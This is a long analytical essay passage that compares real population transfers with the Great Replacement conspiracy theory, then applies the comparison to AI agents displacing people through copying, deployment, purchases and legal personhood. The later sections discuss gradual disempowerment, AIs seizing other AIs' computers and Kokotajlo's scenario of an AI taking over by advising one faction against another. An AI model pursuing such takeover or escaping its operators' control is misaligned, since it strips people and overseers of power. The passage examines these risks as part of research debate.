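Finland can change Åland's autonomy law only with two-thirds majorities in its own parliament and in Åland's. The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, but Sweden continued to take an interest in the islands, and Finland secured an exception for Åland's land rules when it joined the European Union in 1995. The United States' covenant with the Northern Marianas required the land restriction there to last until 25 years after the end of American trusteeship, and neither side could alter that term alone. The Northern Marianas have been free to drop the restriction since 2011, but they have kept it.

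New Caledonia's electoral roll is less secure. The freeze on the roll is in the French constitution, so a government without a broad majority could not remove it in 2026. But the Kanak have no legal veto, and parliament added locally born residents to the roll over the FLNKS's objections. Kanak protection depends on divisions among politicians in Paris and on their fear of more violence.

India's constitution seemed to require a recommendation from Kashmir's constituent assembly before the president could end the state's autonomy. That assembly had dissolved in 1957, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the president could therefore act without it. The state's elected legislature could not object either, because it had been dissolved in 2018. The president's order of August 2019 recorded the consent of the state government, which was then a governor appointed by New Delhi.

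## How can a real population transfer be told from a replacement conspiracy theory?

Kanak leaders who fear settlement from outside can point to Pierre Messmer's 1972 circular, which recommended it. The French writer Renaud Camus has no such document to support his theory. In *Le Grand Remplacement* (2011), he claimed that non-white immigrants, most of them Muslim, were replacing the French and other white Europeans within a generation or two, with the help of elites he calls "replacists". He also describes the immigrants as colonizers.

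The Great Replacement theory is partly based on a real change in population. Immigrants made up about 7 per cent of France's population in 1975 and 11 per cent in 2024, and many other residents have immigrant parents or grandparents. *Public belief in the 'Great Replacement Theory'* (Dennison and Kustov, 2025) breaks the theory into increasingly extreme steps and finds that belief in even the most extreme ones was widespread in Germany. The full theory adds the claims that elites are causing the change deliberately, that they are hiding it and that they mean to harm the West.

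### Older versions

Camus coined the phrase, but the idea is older. Édouard Drumont's bestseller *La France juive* (1886) accused Jews of plotting to destroy France, and soon afterwards the nationalist Maurice Barrès wrote that immigration and a falling birth rate were replacing the French. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, published in Russia in 1903, claimed to reveal a Jewish plan for world domination. *The Times* exposed it as a fabrication in 1921, but by then it had spread across Europe.

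In the 1990s the American white supremacist David Lane popularized the term "white genocide", which his followers usually blamed on Jews. The writer Bat Ye'or then promoted the idea of "Eurabia", a Europe slowly coming under Islamic rule. Camus made immigration the main method and was vaguer about who was responsible. Wippell and Dugan (2026) think this vagueness made the story more flexible, since each audience can supply its own culprit (*Endorsing narratives of white replacement*). White nationalists marching in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017 chanted "Jews will not replace us."

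### The killers who cited it

The man who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had heard the theory on talk radio a year or two earlier. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, he doubted it at first, then began following the news closely and decided that it was true and that Jews were behind it.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and left a manifesto about the "Great Replacement". Davey and Ebner (2019), in *The Great Replacement*, report that he had allegedly given €1,500 to Martin Sellner, the Austrian leader of the far-right movement Generation Identity, and €2,200 to its French branch. That August another gunman killed 23 people in El Paso and wrote of a "Hispanic invasion" of Texas. American colonists had earlier taken Texas from Mexico. In May 2022 a third gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket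 in Buffalo, New York. His manifesto was about immigration, although most Black residents of Buffalo were born in the United States.

Camus has condemned such attacks, and Generation Identity does not openly call for violence. But Camus compares immigration to the Nazi occupation and calls it "genocide by substitution". Someone who believes that may well conclude that killing immigrants is self-defence.

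### From the fringe to governments

American politicians usually use a milder version, in which Democrats let in illegal immigrants to gain voters. In 2022 J. D. Vance, now vice president, warned of an "invasion" that would replace voters. In May 2025 President Donald Trump told South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, that white farmers there were victims of genocide. South African police had counted about 26,000 murders in 2024, 44 of them in farming communities. In December 2025 Trump's National Security Strategy warned of Europe's "civilizational erasure" and predicted that some NATO members would have non-European majorities within decades.

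Alice Weidel, leader of Germany's far-right AfD, embraced the word "remigration" in January 2025, a month before her party came second in the national election. Generation Identity uses the term to mean deporting immigrant communities to make a country ethnically uniform. Physically expelling people is direct violence, although Davey and Ebner call this a non-violent form of ethnic cleansing. Such deportations would also be demographic engineering, openly planned by the people who say they are resisting it.

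*Belief in White Replacement* (Klofstad, Christley and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 2,001 Americans. About a third agreed that powerful politicians and corporate leaders were trying to replace white people with cheaper foreign labourers. Some may only have meant that employers like cheap labour. Believers were more likely to say they were ready for political violence, but the survey cannot show whether the belief was the cause. Hostility to the political establishment was a much better predictor of belief than party or ideology.

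Wippell and Dugan tested whether politicians who endorse the theory encourage extremists. They found 25 endorsements by 16 American politicians in media reports from 2021 to 2023. A statement counted only if it described immigration as a deliberate plot to replace the "true" people, so talk of an invasion alone did not count. They compared the running total of endorsements with 609 white supremacist events, such as marches and banner displays, and about 19,000 cases of propaganda.

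In the state-by-state model, each further endorsement by a state's politicians was associated with about 50 per cent more events and 20 per cent more propaganda there. In an average state, that would mean one event every two months instead of every three. This does not prove that the endorsements caused the events. The running total of endorsements can only rise, so it will correlate with anything else that grew over those three years. Politicians may also make endorsements where anger is already growing, and the study found that endorsements in a state tended to follow a rise in online searches about immigration.

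### The UN report that believers cite

Believers often cite a United Nations study from 2000 as proof of a plan, mainly because of its title, *Replacement Migration*. Demographers call a birth rate "replacement level" if it is just high enough for each generation to replace its parents. The study estimated how many immigrants it would take to make up for the shortfall in births in countries with lower rates.

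The UN Population Division's *Replacement Migration* sets out six scenarios for the period to 2050 and says that they "are not meant to be recommendations in any way". The European Union would need 47 million immigrants over fifty years to keep its population from shrinking, and 674 million to keep the same number of working-age people for each person over 65. South Korea would need 5.1 billion to keep that ratio constant, and the world had about six billion people when the report was published.

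The numbers grow so large because immigrants age too. If a country wants four workers for every pensioner, a million retired immigrants will need four million more workers to support them, and when those workers retire they will need 16 million. The study calls the results of this scenario "totally unrealistic". Joseph Chamie, the division's director, said at a press briefing that immigration could offset a fall in population but could not realistically solve ageing (United Nations, 2000). He suggested raising the retirement age to 75 as one alternative.

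Even at the time, PRB's *The Flap Over Replacement Migration* summarized the conclusion of the UN Population Division's study as a possible need for "huge influxes of immigrants". The study did treat immigration as a serious option, and people who dislike immigration can fairly object to that. But the Division has no power to admit immigrants to any country.

### Five questions to ask

A person can oppose immigration without believing in a plot, and a government running a settlement programme can call anyone who objects a conspiracy theorist. Five questions help to tell a real population transfer from a conspiracy theory.

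1. Is there a named actor with a documented decision? A law or a cabinet minute counts, but a politician's hope that immigrants will vote for him does not.
2. Is there an instrument, such as a budget, a quota or a land grant?
3. Do the newcomers gain power over the residents, or do they arrive with less? This depends on who controls the land, the vote and the police.
4. Can residents change the policy by ordinary politics?
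5. What evidence would show the claim to be false?

Indonesia's settlement of Papua was clearly a real programme. The government ran and paid for it, and soldiers protected the newcomers. Papuans had never had a free vote on Indonesian rule. Anyone who doubted the claim could have checked the budgets and the census, and would have been right if the Papuan share of the population had held steady. This evidence does not establish the motive, which Indonesia says was to relieve poverty.

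Nobody has produced a record of the decision to replace Europeans that the Great Replacement theory alleges. European states publish their visa quotas and asylum budgets, and they admit people mainly to work, study, join relatives or escape danger. Most immigrants arrive with less power than residents. They usually cannot vote in national elections until they become citizens, and they live under laws that others made.

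Voters can also change immigration policy, though sometimes slowly. British governments promised for more than a decade to cut net migration while it mostly stayed high or rose, which gave voters good reason to feel ignored. Ministers then tightened the visa rules, and net migration fell from over 900,000 in the year to mid-2023 to about 200,000 two years later. A government secretly trying to replace its people would have been unlikely to tighten those rules.

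Camus says the Great Replacement "does not need a definition". He also treats the French-born grandchildren of immigrants as foreigners, so neither citizenship nor a lifetime in France could count as evidence against him. The American version, in which Democrats use immigration to gain voters, is easier to check. Some Democrats did say openly that they expected a more diverse electorate to help them. But illegal immigrants cannot vote in federal elections and have few ways to become citizens, and in 2024 Trump won nearly half of Hispanic voters.

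### Assam

The answers are less clear for Assam, in north-east India, where the migration was real and officials had at times encouraged it. Under British rule, large numbers of Bengali peasants, most of them Muslim, came to farm the Brahmaputra valley. In 1931 a British census official compared them to an invading army. In the 1940s a provincial government led by the Muslim League opened grazing reserves to settlers to "grow more food", though the viceroy, Lord Wavell, thought the real aim was to increase the Muslim population. More people came after the partition of India in 1947 and during Bangladesh's war of independence in 1971, many of them Hindu. Muslims made up about 25 per cent of Assam's population in 1971 and 34 per cent in 2011, partly because they had more children than other groups.

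From 1979 to 1985, a mass movement in the Indian state of Assam demanded that the government find and deport illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. In February 1983, mobs killed around 2,000 Muslim villagers at Nellie in one day. The agreement that ended the movement in 1985 made 25 March 1971 the cut-off date for citizenship.

Estimates of how many people had come illegally were often little better than guesses. In 2004 a minister told India's parliament that five million illegal Bangladeshis lived in Assam, then withdrew the figure because it rested on hearsay. According to *Assam's National Register of Citizenship* (Ranjan, 2018), Bangladesh's government has repeatedly said that none of its citizens are in India illegally.

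The National Register of Citizens was supposed to settle the matter by requiring residents to prove with documents that they or their ancestors had lived in Assam before the cut-off date. The final list, in August 2019, included 31,121,004 people and left out 1,906,657, or 5.8 per cent of applicants, according to Lokmat Times' *NRC final list out, excludes over 19 lakh people* (2019). A draft a year earlier had left out about four million, so roughly half of those people must have shown that they belonged on the list.

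Even the final number includes citizens who lacked the right papers, so it is not a count of illegal immigrants. Siddique and Ramachandran (2024) describe a family in which officials accepted one of a woman's children and rejected others. By most accounts many of those left out were Hindus. Politicians who had demanded the register complained that it excluded too few people. They had some reason to distrust it, since government auditors later found irregularities, but some of them would probably have accepted only a higher number.

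There was a documented policy in Assam before 1947, but there is no good evidence that any government organized the later migration. Indian governments tolerated it, however. A 1983 law made illegal immigrants harder to deport from Assam than from other states, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2005. Most migrants were poor farmers with little power, although many later gained the vote. Residents who objected could use ordinary politics, and a party that grew out of the protest movement won the December 1985 state election.

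People left off the register can appeal to special tribunals. Global Voices' *Citizenship in limbo* (2026) reports that cases were continuing in August 2026 and that the government was moving some non-Muslims out of the tribunals. Those non-Muslims can apply for citizenship under a 2019 law that excludes Muslims, who still risk detention and deportation. This documented state policy changes who counts as a citizen on the basis of religion, so it fits the definition of demographic engineering better than most of the migration it is meant to correct.

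### What if the planners kept it secret?

Governments have often denied or hidden real programmes, so a lack of proof may only mean that the planners were careful. Israel's cabinet has approved settlements in secret, and Bahrain has never admitted to naturalizing Sunnis for political reasons.

Moving hundreds of thousands of people is hard to hide. Someone has to house them, pay for land and issue papers, and the next census will count them. A journalist revealed the Israeli decision within months, and Bahrain's new citizens showed up in its census. The purpose of a transfer is easier to hide, as the inconclusive inquiry into Sabah's identity cards showed.

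Sometimes the pattern of settlement shows its purpose, as it did along China's border with the Soviet Union. Immigrants in France mostly live in and around large cities, where there is work, and usually have to wait at least five years to apply for citizenship. If elites were placing immigrants in the country to take power, one might expect the elites to send them to closely contested districts instead and make them citizens quickly.

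A failed search for a secret plan is stronger evidence against it when the search would probably have found a real one. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a government is secretly replacing its people at 10 per cent. In a country with a free press, open budgets and rival parties, a fifteen-year search might have a 90 per cent chance of finding proof of a real plan. If it finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 1 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.91). Where the government jails journalists and closes its records, the search might have a 30 per cent chance of finding proof of a real plan, and finding nothing would lower the estimate only to about 7 per cent.

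## How could AI agents displace people without breaking the law?

AI agents could displace people without anyone deciding to do it. Firms, ministries and households might each adopt agents for ordinary reasons, and together leave people with little say over the society they live in. This differs from the accusation that a government is secretly replacing its people, which requires evidence that somebody decided to do so.

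The argument has three premises.

1. Operators can create AI agents in great numbers, much faster than people can raise children or move settlers.
2. Each step, such as starting an agent, hiring it or selling its operator a building, can be a boundary-respecting act, one that violates nobody's body, property or legal rights.
3. Influence over a society tends to follow numbers, wealth and usefulness.

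If all three premises are true, people could lose control of a society without anyone breaking a rule. The second premise is plausible because most laws apply to acts one at a time. Some laws limit totals, as competition law does when it stops one company from buying all its rivals, but a legislature has to see the need for such a limit and pass it in time. The third premise is weaker, because foreign workers in the Gulf are both numerous and useful but have no part in governing.

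A lawful process can still depend on the threat of force. If an agent's operator buys a building and the tenants refuse to leave, police will remove them.

### Safety as respect for boundaries

Some researchers have proposed defining the core of AI safety as respect for boundaries. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, uses "boundary" to mean a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. He thinks whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether people can maintain certain boundaries.

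David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) hoped to build a safety standard on this idea. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his 2022 conjecture that an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if a certain set of features, all understandable to people, stayed near zero. The main candidates for these features would be violations of boundaries. Engineers would then not have to teach an AI system all of ethics. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple expected this approach to protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the body's own boundary.

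Lawful displacement could pass this test at every step, because others can make a family poorer without entering its yard. The Kiowas' plots had legal boundaries too, but were too small for a herd. Critch argues that boundaries matter in bargaining because they protect what each side can return to if the talks fail, but the boundary around a home doesn't protect the income that pays for it.

Critch also counts the boundaries around territories and human civilization, so a whole society's loss of control might violate a boundary even if no individual's was violated. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agrees that boundaries will not cover all of safety. His most ambitious aim is a rule against excluding humans from cooperation, which would address displacement directly, but he says he hasn't thought much about how it would work. A reader points out in a comment there that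 the boundaries of property and communities depend on local law and custom. Anyone who can change the law can therefore move those boundaries, as Congress did on the reservations.

### From settlement to deployment

The closest AI equivalent of settlement is deployment, when a firm or ministry puts agents into jobs people used to do. The match is loose, because settlers make their own political order, while agents follow an operator's instructions. Deployment is more like bringing labourers to Fiji or the Gulf. It could take away the leverage residents have from being able to withhold their labour, even if the agents never own or govern anything.

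This loss is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't neglect people too badly. The second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

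In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If agents did most of the work, labour's share would fall. Consumer spending's share would then fall too, unless governments redistributed far more income than they ever have.

Governments would also depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less reason to give its people a say in government. Automated police and armies would remove another check on governments, since human soldiers can refuse orders. The generals who seized Algiers in 1961 failed because most conscripts would not follow them. With an automated army, the outcome might have depended on who controlled the software.

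AI agents could displace people even if nobody wants it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a government may fear falling behind another state. Employers can copy an agent in moments, while a person needs years of training. The law also requires employers to pay payroll taxes and take safety measures for people, but not for software. Young people who expect agents to take over a profession may stop training for it, which gives employers even more reason to use agents.

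Attempts to protect people in one area can make them more vulnerable in another. If a government paid everyone an income out of AI profits, people would still have money to spend. But they would depend on the government just when it no longer needed their work and taxes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* presents an argument and does not measure whether the process has begun. Its claim about labour has some historical support, including the Aboriginal stockmen's strike, but the Congo Free State showed that being needed is not enough to protect people.

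### From births to copies

Copying AI agents closely resembles raising a group's birth rate, but it works much faster because each copy is ready to work at once, with the same training as the original. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime if the hardware were available.

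Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and 100,000 AI agents, and the agents double in number every year. If each agent could vote, there would be 6.4 million agent voters after six years and 12.8 million after seven, so agents would become the majority during the seventh year. Starting with 10,000 agents would delay this until the tenth year. In the earlier example, a group with twice its neighbours' birth rate took about 46 years to become a majority of voters.

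It is also hard to say what counts as one agent. An operator might start a million copies on the morning of an election and shut them down that evening. A five-year residence requirement like Åland's would prevent this only if officials could tell a single long-running agent from a series of replacements.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that once someone can "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", a democracy has to change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The conclusion is hard to avoid, because if copies can vote and anyone may make them, whoever can afford the most copies wins the election.

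One remedy in Shulman and Bostrom's earlier paper is for copies and their maker to share a single vote. If a woman made 999 copies of herself, each of the 1,000 would have a thousandth of a vote, and she would gain no voting power by making more. Shulman and Bostrom expect people would adopt a rule like this if humans could duplicate themselves, so applying it to digital minds need not be unfair. In the later paper, they add that a state might limit the political power of illegally made copies to discourage people from making them.

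Both papers are about digital minds that may be conscious or otherwise matter morally. Refusing agents the vote wrongs nobody if they don't matter morally. But if they do, and they greatly outnumber people, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to govern, and they could then rewrite the laws on property and welfare. Permanently refusing them the vote would resemble what Ceylon did to its estate workers.

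Equal treatment could also hurt people financially. For example, a government might divide $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, giving each $10,000. If 900 million digital minds gained an equal claim, each share would fall to $1,000. That might be plenty for a digital mind that needs only a little electricity and hardware, but a person could not live on it. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people's interests could suffer this way even if nobody violated a moral duty towards them.

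Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people and digital minds could both do well out of a compromise. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, even 0.01 per cent of all resources might give people most of what they want. It would be hard to make that guarantee last once people were a tiny minority, a problem Lebanon's Christians face on a much smaller scale. Most digital minds could be designed to want to keep the agreement, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be right to secure someone's consent by designing their preferences in advance.

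### From land sales to energy and computing capacity

Sales are the closest historical parallel, because AI agents would need no rights of their own. A company can already buy land, electricity or computing capacity, and the seller loses the same thing whether a manager or an agent chose to buy it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America today, which remain marginal within the states around them even though modern tools help their artists make more elaborate work and their tribes stay in contact. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, partly because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

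The milder loss can lead to the more serious one when something is in fixed supply. Suppose total spending in an economy is $100, of which people spend $90 and businesses run by agents spend $10. Total spending then grows eighteenfold to $1,800, while people's spending doubles to $180. If everyone always spends the same fraction on renting land, rents rise eighteenfold. People have twice as much money but can afford only a ninth as much land, so their share of the land falls from 90 per cent to 10.

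Homeowners could refuse to sell, but rising property taxes might eventually force them out. A 1 per cent tax on a $300,000 house is $3,000 a year, and it would rise to $54,000 if the house became eighteen times as valuable. American counties took many allotted plots from Native American owners who could not pay a much smaller tax. A legislature could prevent this by capping the tax, if people still had enough influence to get the cap passed.

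Sales of other assets could also add up to a loss that no single seller intends. A shareholder in a local power company may gain by selling at a high price to a business run by agents, even if the new owner then sells most of the electricity to data centres. The shareholder's neighbours pay higher bills but have no say in the sale. Families on a divided reservation faced the same problem when each could sell its land without the others' agreement.

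Computing capacity is less like land, because manufacturers can make more of it. If one buyer takes this year's supply, others may be able to buy next year's. Energy is in between, since companies can build more power stations, but these take years and need land and fuel.

### From sponsored settlers to Harari's "AI immigrants"

AI agents have sponsors, as many settlers did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari emphasized this in a talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He described agents as "AI immigrants" that will cross borders at the speed of light without visas. He expected them to bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but also to take jobs, change every country's culture and have "dubious political loyalties", most probably to a company or government in the United States or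 China. He was certain that such complaints would be true of AI, though he was not sure they were true of all human immigrants.

Later in the session, Harari retold the legend of Vortigern, which he called part myth and part history. In his version, the king's Anglo-Saxon mercenaries saw that Britain was rich and its people weak and disunited, so they took it over. Harari said leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, yet they plan to have AI fight their wars without considering that it could take power from them.

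The immigrants and the mercenaries illustrate different dangers. An agent loyal to a foreign company threatens the country that admits it by obeying that company, whereas the mercenaries became a threat when they stopped obeying their sponsors. A government can respond to an obedient agent by regulating or excluding the company, but if the agent has stopped obeying, the company may not be able to control it either. Mexico faced both possibilities in Texas, where it could not be sure whether the colonists would serve the United States or act for themselves.

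AI agents closely resemble sponsored settlers when their sponsor relies on them but can't supervise them closely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, much as distance kept Mexican officials from knowing what happened in the colonies. But Vortigern's mercenaries are a poor example of lawful displacement because, according to the monk Gildas, who wrote the earliest surviving account, they complained about their rations and then plundered the island.

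### From naturalization to legal personhood

Harari ended his talk by asking leaders whether their countries would recognize AIs as legal persons, which would let AIs own property and go to court. Many countries already recognize companies as legal persons, New Zealand has recognized rivers, and India has recognized certain Hindu gods. Human executives or trustees have so far made the decisions for all of these, but Harari argued that an AI could make its own. He also asked what other countries would do if the United States recognized millions of AIs and those AIs started companies that wanted to trade abroad.

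Legal personhood resembles naturalization in that a legislature can grant or withhold either without anyone moving. Ceylon's 1948 law and Sabah's identity cards showed how much citizenship can matter. But legal personhood doesn't bring the vote, as citizenship usually does, so an AI with the legal status of a company could own a city's housing and still be unable to vote in the city's elections.

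No country appears to let an AI system vote or own property in its own name. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was a publicity gesture with no known legal effect. The same year, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but more than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, and the European Commission did not take it up. In 2023 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court ruled that a patent application could not name an AI system as the inventor, because the law requires the inventor to be human.

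At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also deny it to animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. These bans are easier to undo than a constitutional rule, since a later legislature can repeal them.

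Governments and candidates have also tried to give AI systems a public role without making them legal persons. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for it. A year earlier, a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He lost heavily, but if he had won, he, not the chatbot, would legally have been the mayor.

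Company law might offer a way around AI agents' lack of legal personhood. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company without any human members. The program would control the company's property without legally owning it. Many US states dissolve a company after 90 days without members, though two companies that own each other might avoid this. Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept such an arrangement.

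Most operators would not need their AI agents to have legal personhood, because they could act through a company. A company's owner can let agents run its daily business and approve whatever they recommend. The company can already buy land, sue people and, in the United States, spend money to influence elections. She remains its legal owner and has only one vote, however many agents she runs. But if the company buys the building where a family rents a flat and lawfully ends the lease, the family has to leave, just as it would if an AI owned the building.

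## Where does the comparison with settlers fail?

In most of the historical cases, war, deportation or occupation came before the lawful transfers or ran alongside them. If a company's AI agents bought a building, a family that refused to leave would face the police, but nobody would have conquered the city beforehand.

### How much force stood behind the cases

The table sorts twenty of the main cases by the most serious force that accompanied the change.

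| Level of force | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct violence | Australia, French Algeria, Texas, Cherokee removal, Rhodesia, Soviet Latvia, Papua, Xinjiang, the West Bank, Fiji after 1987 |
| Background coercion | Allotment on American reservations, New Zealand's land court, Ceylon's citizenship law, foreign workers in the Gulf, Sabah's identity cards, Bahrain's new citizens, Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship |
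| Neither | French Canadian births, Catholic growth in Northern Ireland, Haredi births in Israel |

Some of these placements understate the role of force. Allotment looks milder if the account starts in 1887, because that leaves out the American army forcing the Kiowas onto their reservation in the 1870s. Disease also helped the newcomers by killing many of the existing inhabitants, in Fiji and Australia as well as in the Americas.

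The three cases in the last row concern births in communities that already lived in the area. In the twenty cases, newcomers never took control from the residents without at least background coercion.

History therefore gives little reason to think that AI agents could displace people with no force at all. It gives more reason to think that police and courts can be enough force once the law favours the buyer. But unlike the Kiowas, who had no vote in Congress, voters in a democracy can still change the law on AI.

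Three in twenty is not a rate, because people write about population changes that somebody fought over. Peaceful ones may have left fewer records.

### Newcomers that belong to residents

Companies build, train and own AI agents, and the profits go to people. When an insurance company replaces its clerks with agents, its shareholders gain and its clerks lose, and both may live in the same town. This is closer to a plantation owner bringing in labourers than to one people replacing another.

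Human ownership of AI agents makes the problem easier in one respect, since a government can tax the owners without controlling the agents. Suppose a firm replaces 100 workers who earn $50,000 each with agents that cost $1 million a year, saving $4 million. A tax of half the saving would pay each former worker $20,000 a year. But owners can also vote, lobby and give money to parties that oppose the tax. In most countries, many of the owners will be foreigners, who are harder to tax. Ownership will also matter less if owners can no longer supervise their agents.

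Georgia's settlers could elect politicians who would give them Cherokee land. AI agents can't vote, so a legislature could limit or ban them without taking political rights from anyone. It would still have to overcome opposition from the people and businesses that had come to rely on them.

### What agents need and how they multiply

Agents are less likely to physically expel people than settlers were on a farming frontier. Settlers wanted the farmland that residents lived on, so one group had to give it up. Agents need electricity and computing capacity, and a data centre can run many of them on little land. People could lose their jobs to agents and keep their homes, at least until rents and energy prices rose.

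The change may also be harder to notice than a settlement on a hilltop, because agents in a single data centre can work for firms in every town. But a government can cut off one data centre's power more easily than it can evict ten thousand farmers, provided the country's hospitals and banks don't depend on the same machines.

Operators can copy agents in minutes, which leaves much less time to react than a difference in birth rates or a settlement programme does. But hardware limits how many agents can run at once. A country with a million chips that can each run ten agents can run ten million. After that, the number can grow only as fast as companies add chips or make the software more efficient. If capacity grew by 30 per cent a year, the number of agents would double about every 2.6 years.

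Operators can also shut down copies of an agent in minutes, whereas Israel needed soldiers to carry settlers off the rooftops of Yamit. Shutting down an agent can harm it only if it has interests that count morally, and nobody knows whether it does.

Limits on human births and migration seriously harm people. A limit on new copies of AI agents costs operators money and may deprive customers of something useful, but it doesn't stop anyone from having a child or reaching safety. Even if agents can have interests, an agent that nobody has created has none yet. Some philosophers, though, think it is a loss when a good life never begins. It would be harder to justify excluding agents that already existed and had interests, so a government that wants limits has a moral reason to set them early.

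### Would AIs protect human property?

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs' lack of legal rights could itself be dangerous. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He argues that an AI with no property has little to lose by rebelling, but one that can earn wages and own things has a reason to defend the legal system that protects its property. He would give these rights to future AIs with consistent goals, not to the systems that existed when he wrote in early 2026.

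Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Each of their residents would get about $3,000 if it were divided equally. Assadi thinks they leave it alone mainly because taking it would make everyone wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by 80 per cent after the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain. A civil war was also under way, so the seizures can't explain the whole fall.

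He expects AIs to reason the same way. If there are many kinds of AI, the weaker ones will realize that better models will one day make them obsolete too, so they will have reason to oppose a rule that lets useful AIs rob useless people.

This argument doesn't require AIs to like people or need their work. Assadi contrasts it with *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in which the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib also propose rights for AIs. Their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, for example to maintain data centres. In Assadi's version, people could live on rents and dividends without working.

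Assadi also disagrees with Salib and Goldstein about alignment, meaning how well an AI's goals match what its makers want. Salib and Goldstein take the level of alignment as given, but Assadi thinks paying AIs wages would improve it, because a company could recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to hand over some of their pay.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs that work could draw a line between themselves and people who produce nothing, and so rob people without threatening one another. Assadi replied that any AI may later end up among those who produce nothing, when it is obsolete but still owns its savings. This is a good reply if AIs expect to become obsolete, but an AI that expects its owner to keep upgrading it has less to fear.

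Filan also pointed out that AIs would gain more from theft than human conquerors do. The United States can't turn Alaska into more copies of its best workers, but an AI that seized a weaker AI's computers could run copies of itself on them. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck them. Filan thought valuable computers would be well guarded. Both men treated the question as open.

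People don't respect the property of animals, and AIs might come to see people in a similar way. Assadi thinks the comparison with animals fails because an ant can't understand an offer. He instead compares people to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure but is in no danger of being robbed by Amazon. Yet the man is safe largely because courts and police have authority over both him and the company. The example doesn't show who would protect him if Amazon's side also ran the courts and the police.

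### What conquerors took and what they left

Assadi argues that total expropriation has been rare, even when one side was far stronger. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He also tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese and turn their farms into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

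The Mongol story weakens Assadi's case, because the Chinese survived by being worth taxing. The British in India also lived off a population they needed. His examples of restraint come mostly from empires that exploited people, but his argument has to hold for people whom nobody needs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, draws the opposite lesson from the Spanish conquests. He compares Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru with Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each led a small force with better, but not overwhelmingly better, weapons and relied on local allies and skilful diplomacy. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without godlike technology, perhaps by advising one group of people against another and ending up in charge.

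Critics reply that smallpox and other diseases had already devastated the American empires. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that even if disease killed 90 per cent of a population, a few hundred men would not find it easy to rule the survivors.

Assadi and Kokotajlo can both be right about Mexico, because a people can keep a good deal of property and still lose power. Assadi looks at what the losers kept, and Kokotajlo at who ruled afterwards. The city of Tlaxcala, which fought alongside Cortés, kept some of its land, but Spain governed Mexico for three centuries.

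Assadi accepts that expropriation in Tasmania was nearly total and may have served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had lost many skills, though scholars dispute how many. British colonists killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting in the early nineteenth century and moved most survivors to Flinders Island, where the majority died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are still alive.

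Assadi explains the outcome by the size of the gap between the two sides and the lack of a shared property system. He adds that the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with. This last point is doubtful, since the colony's governor, George Arthur, later said the British had made a fatal error by not making a treaty at the start.

### The Cherokee and allotment as tests

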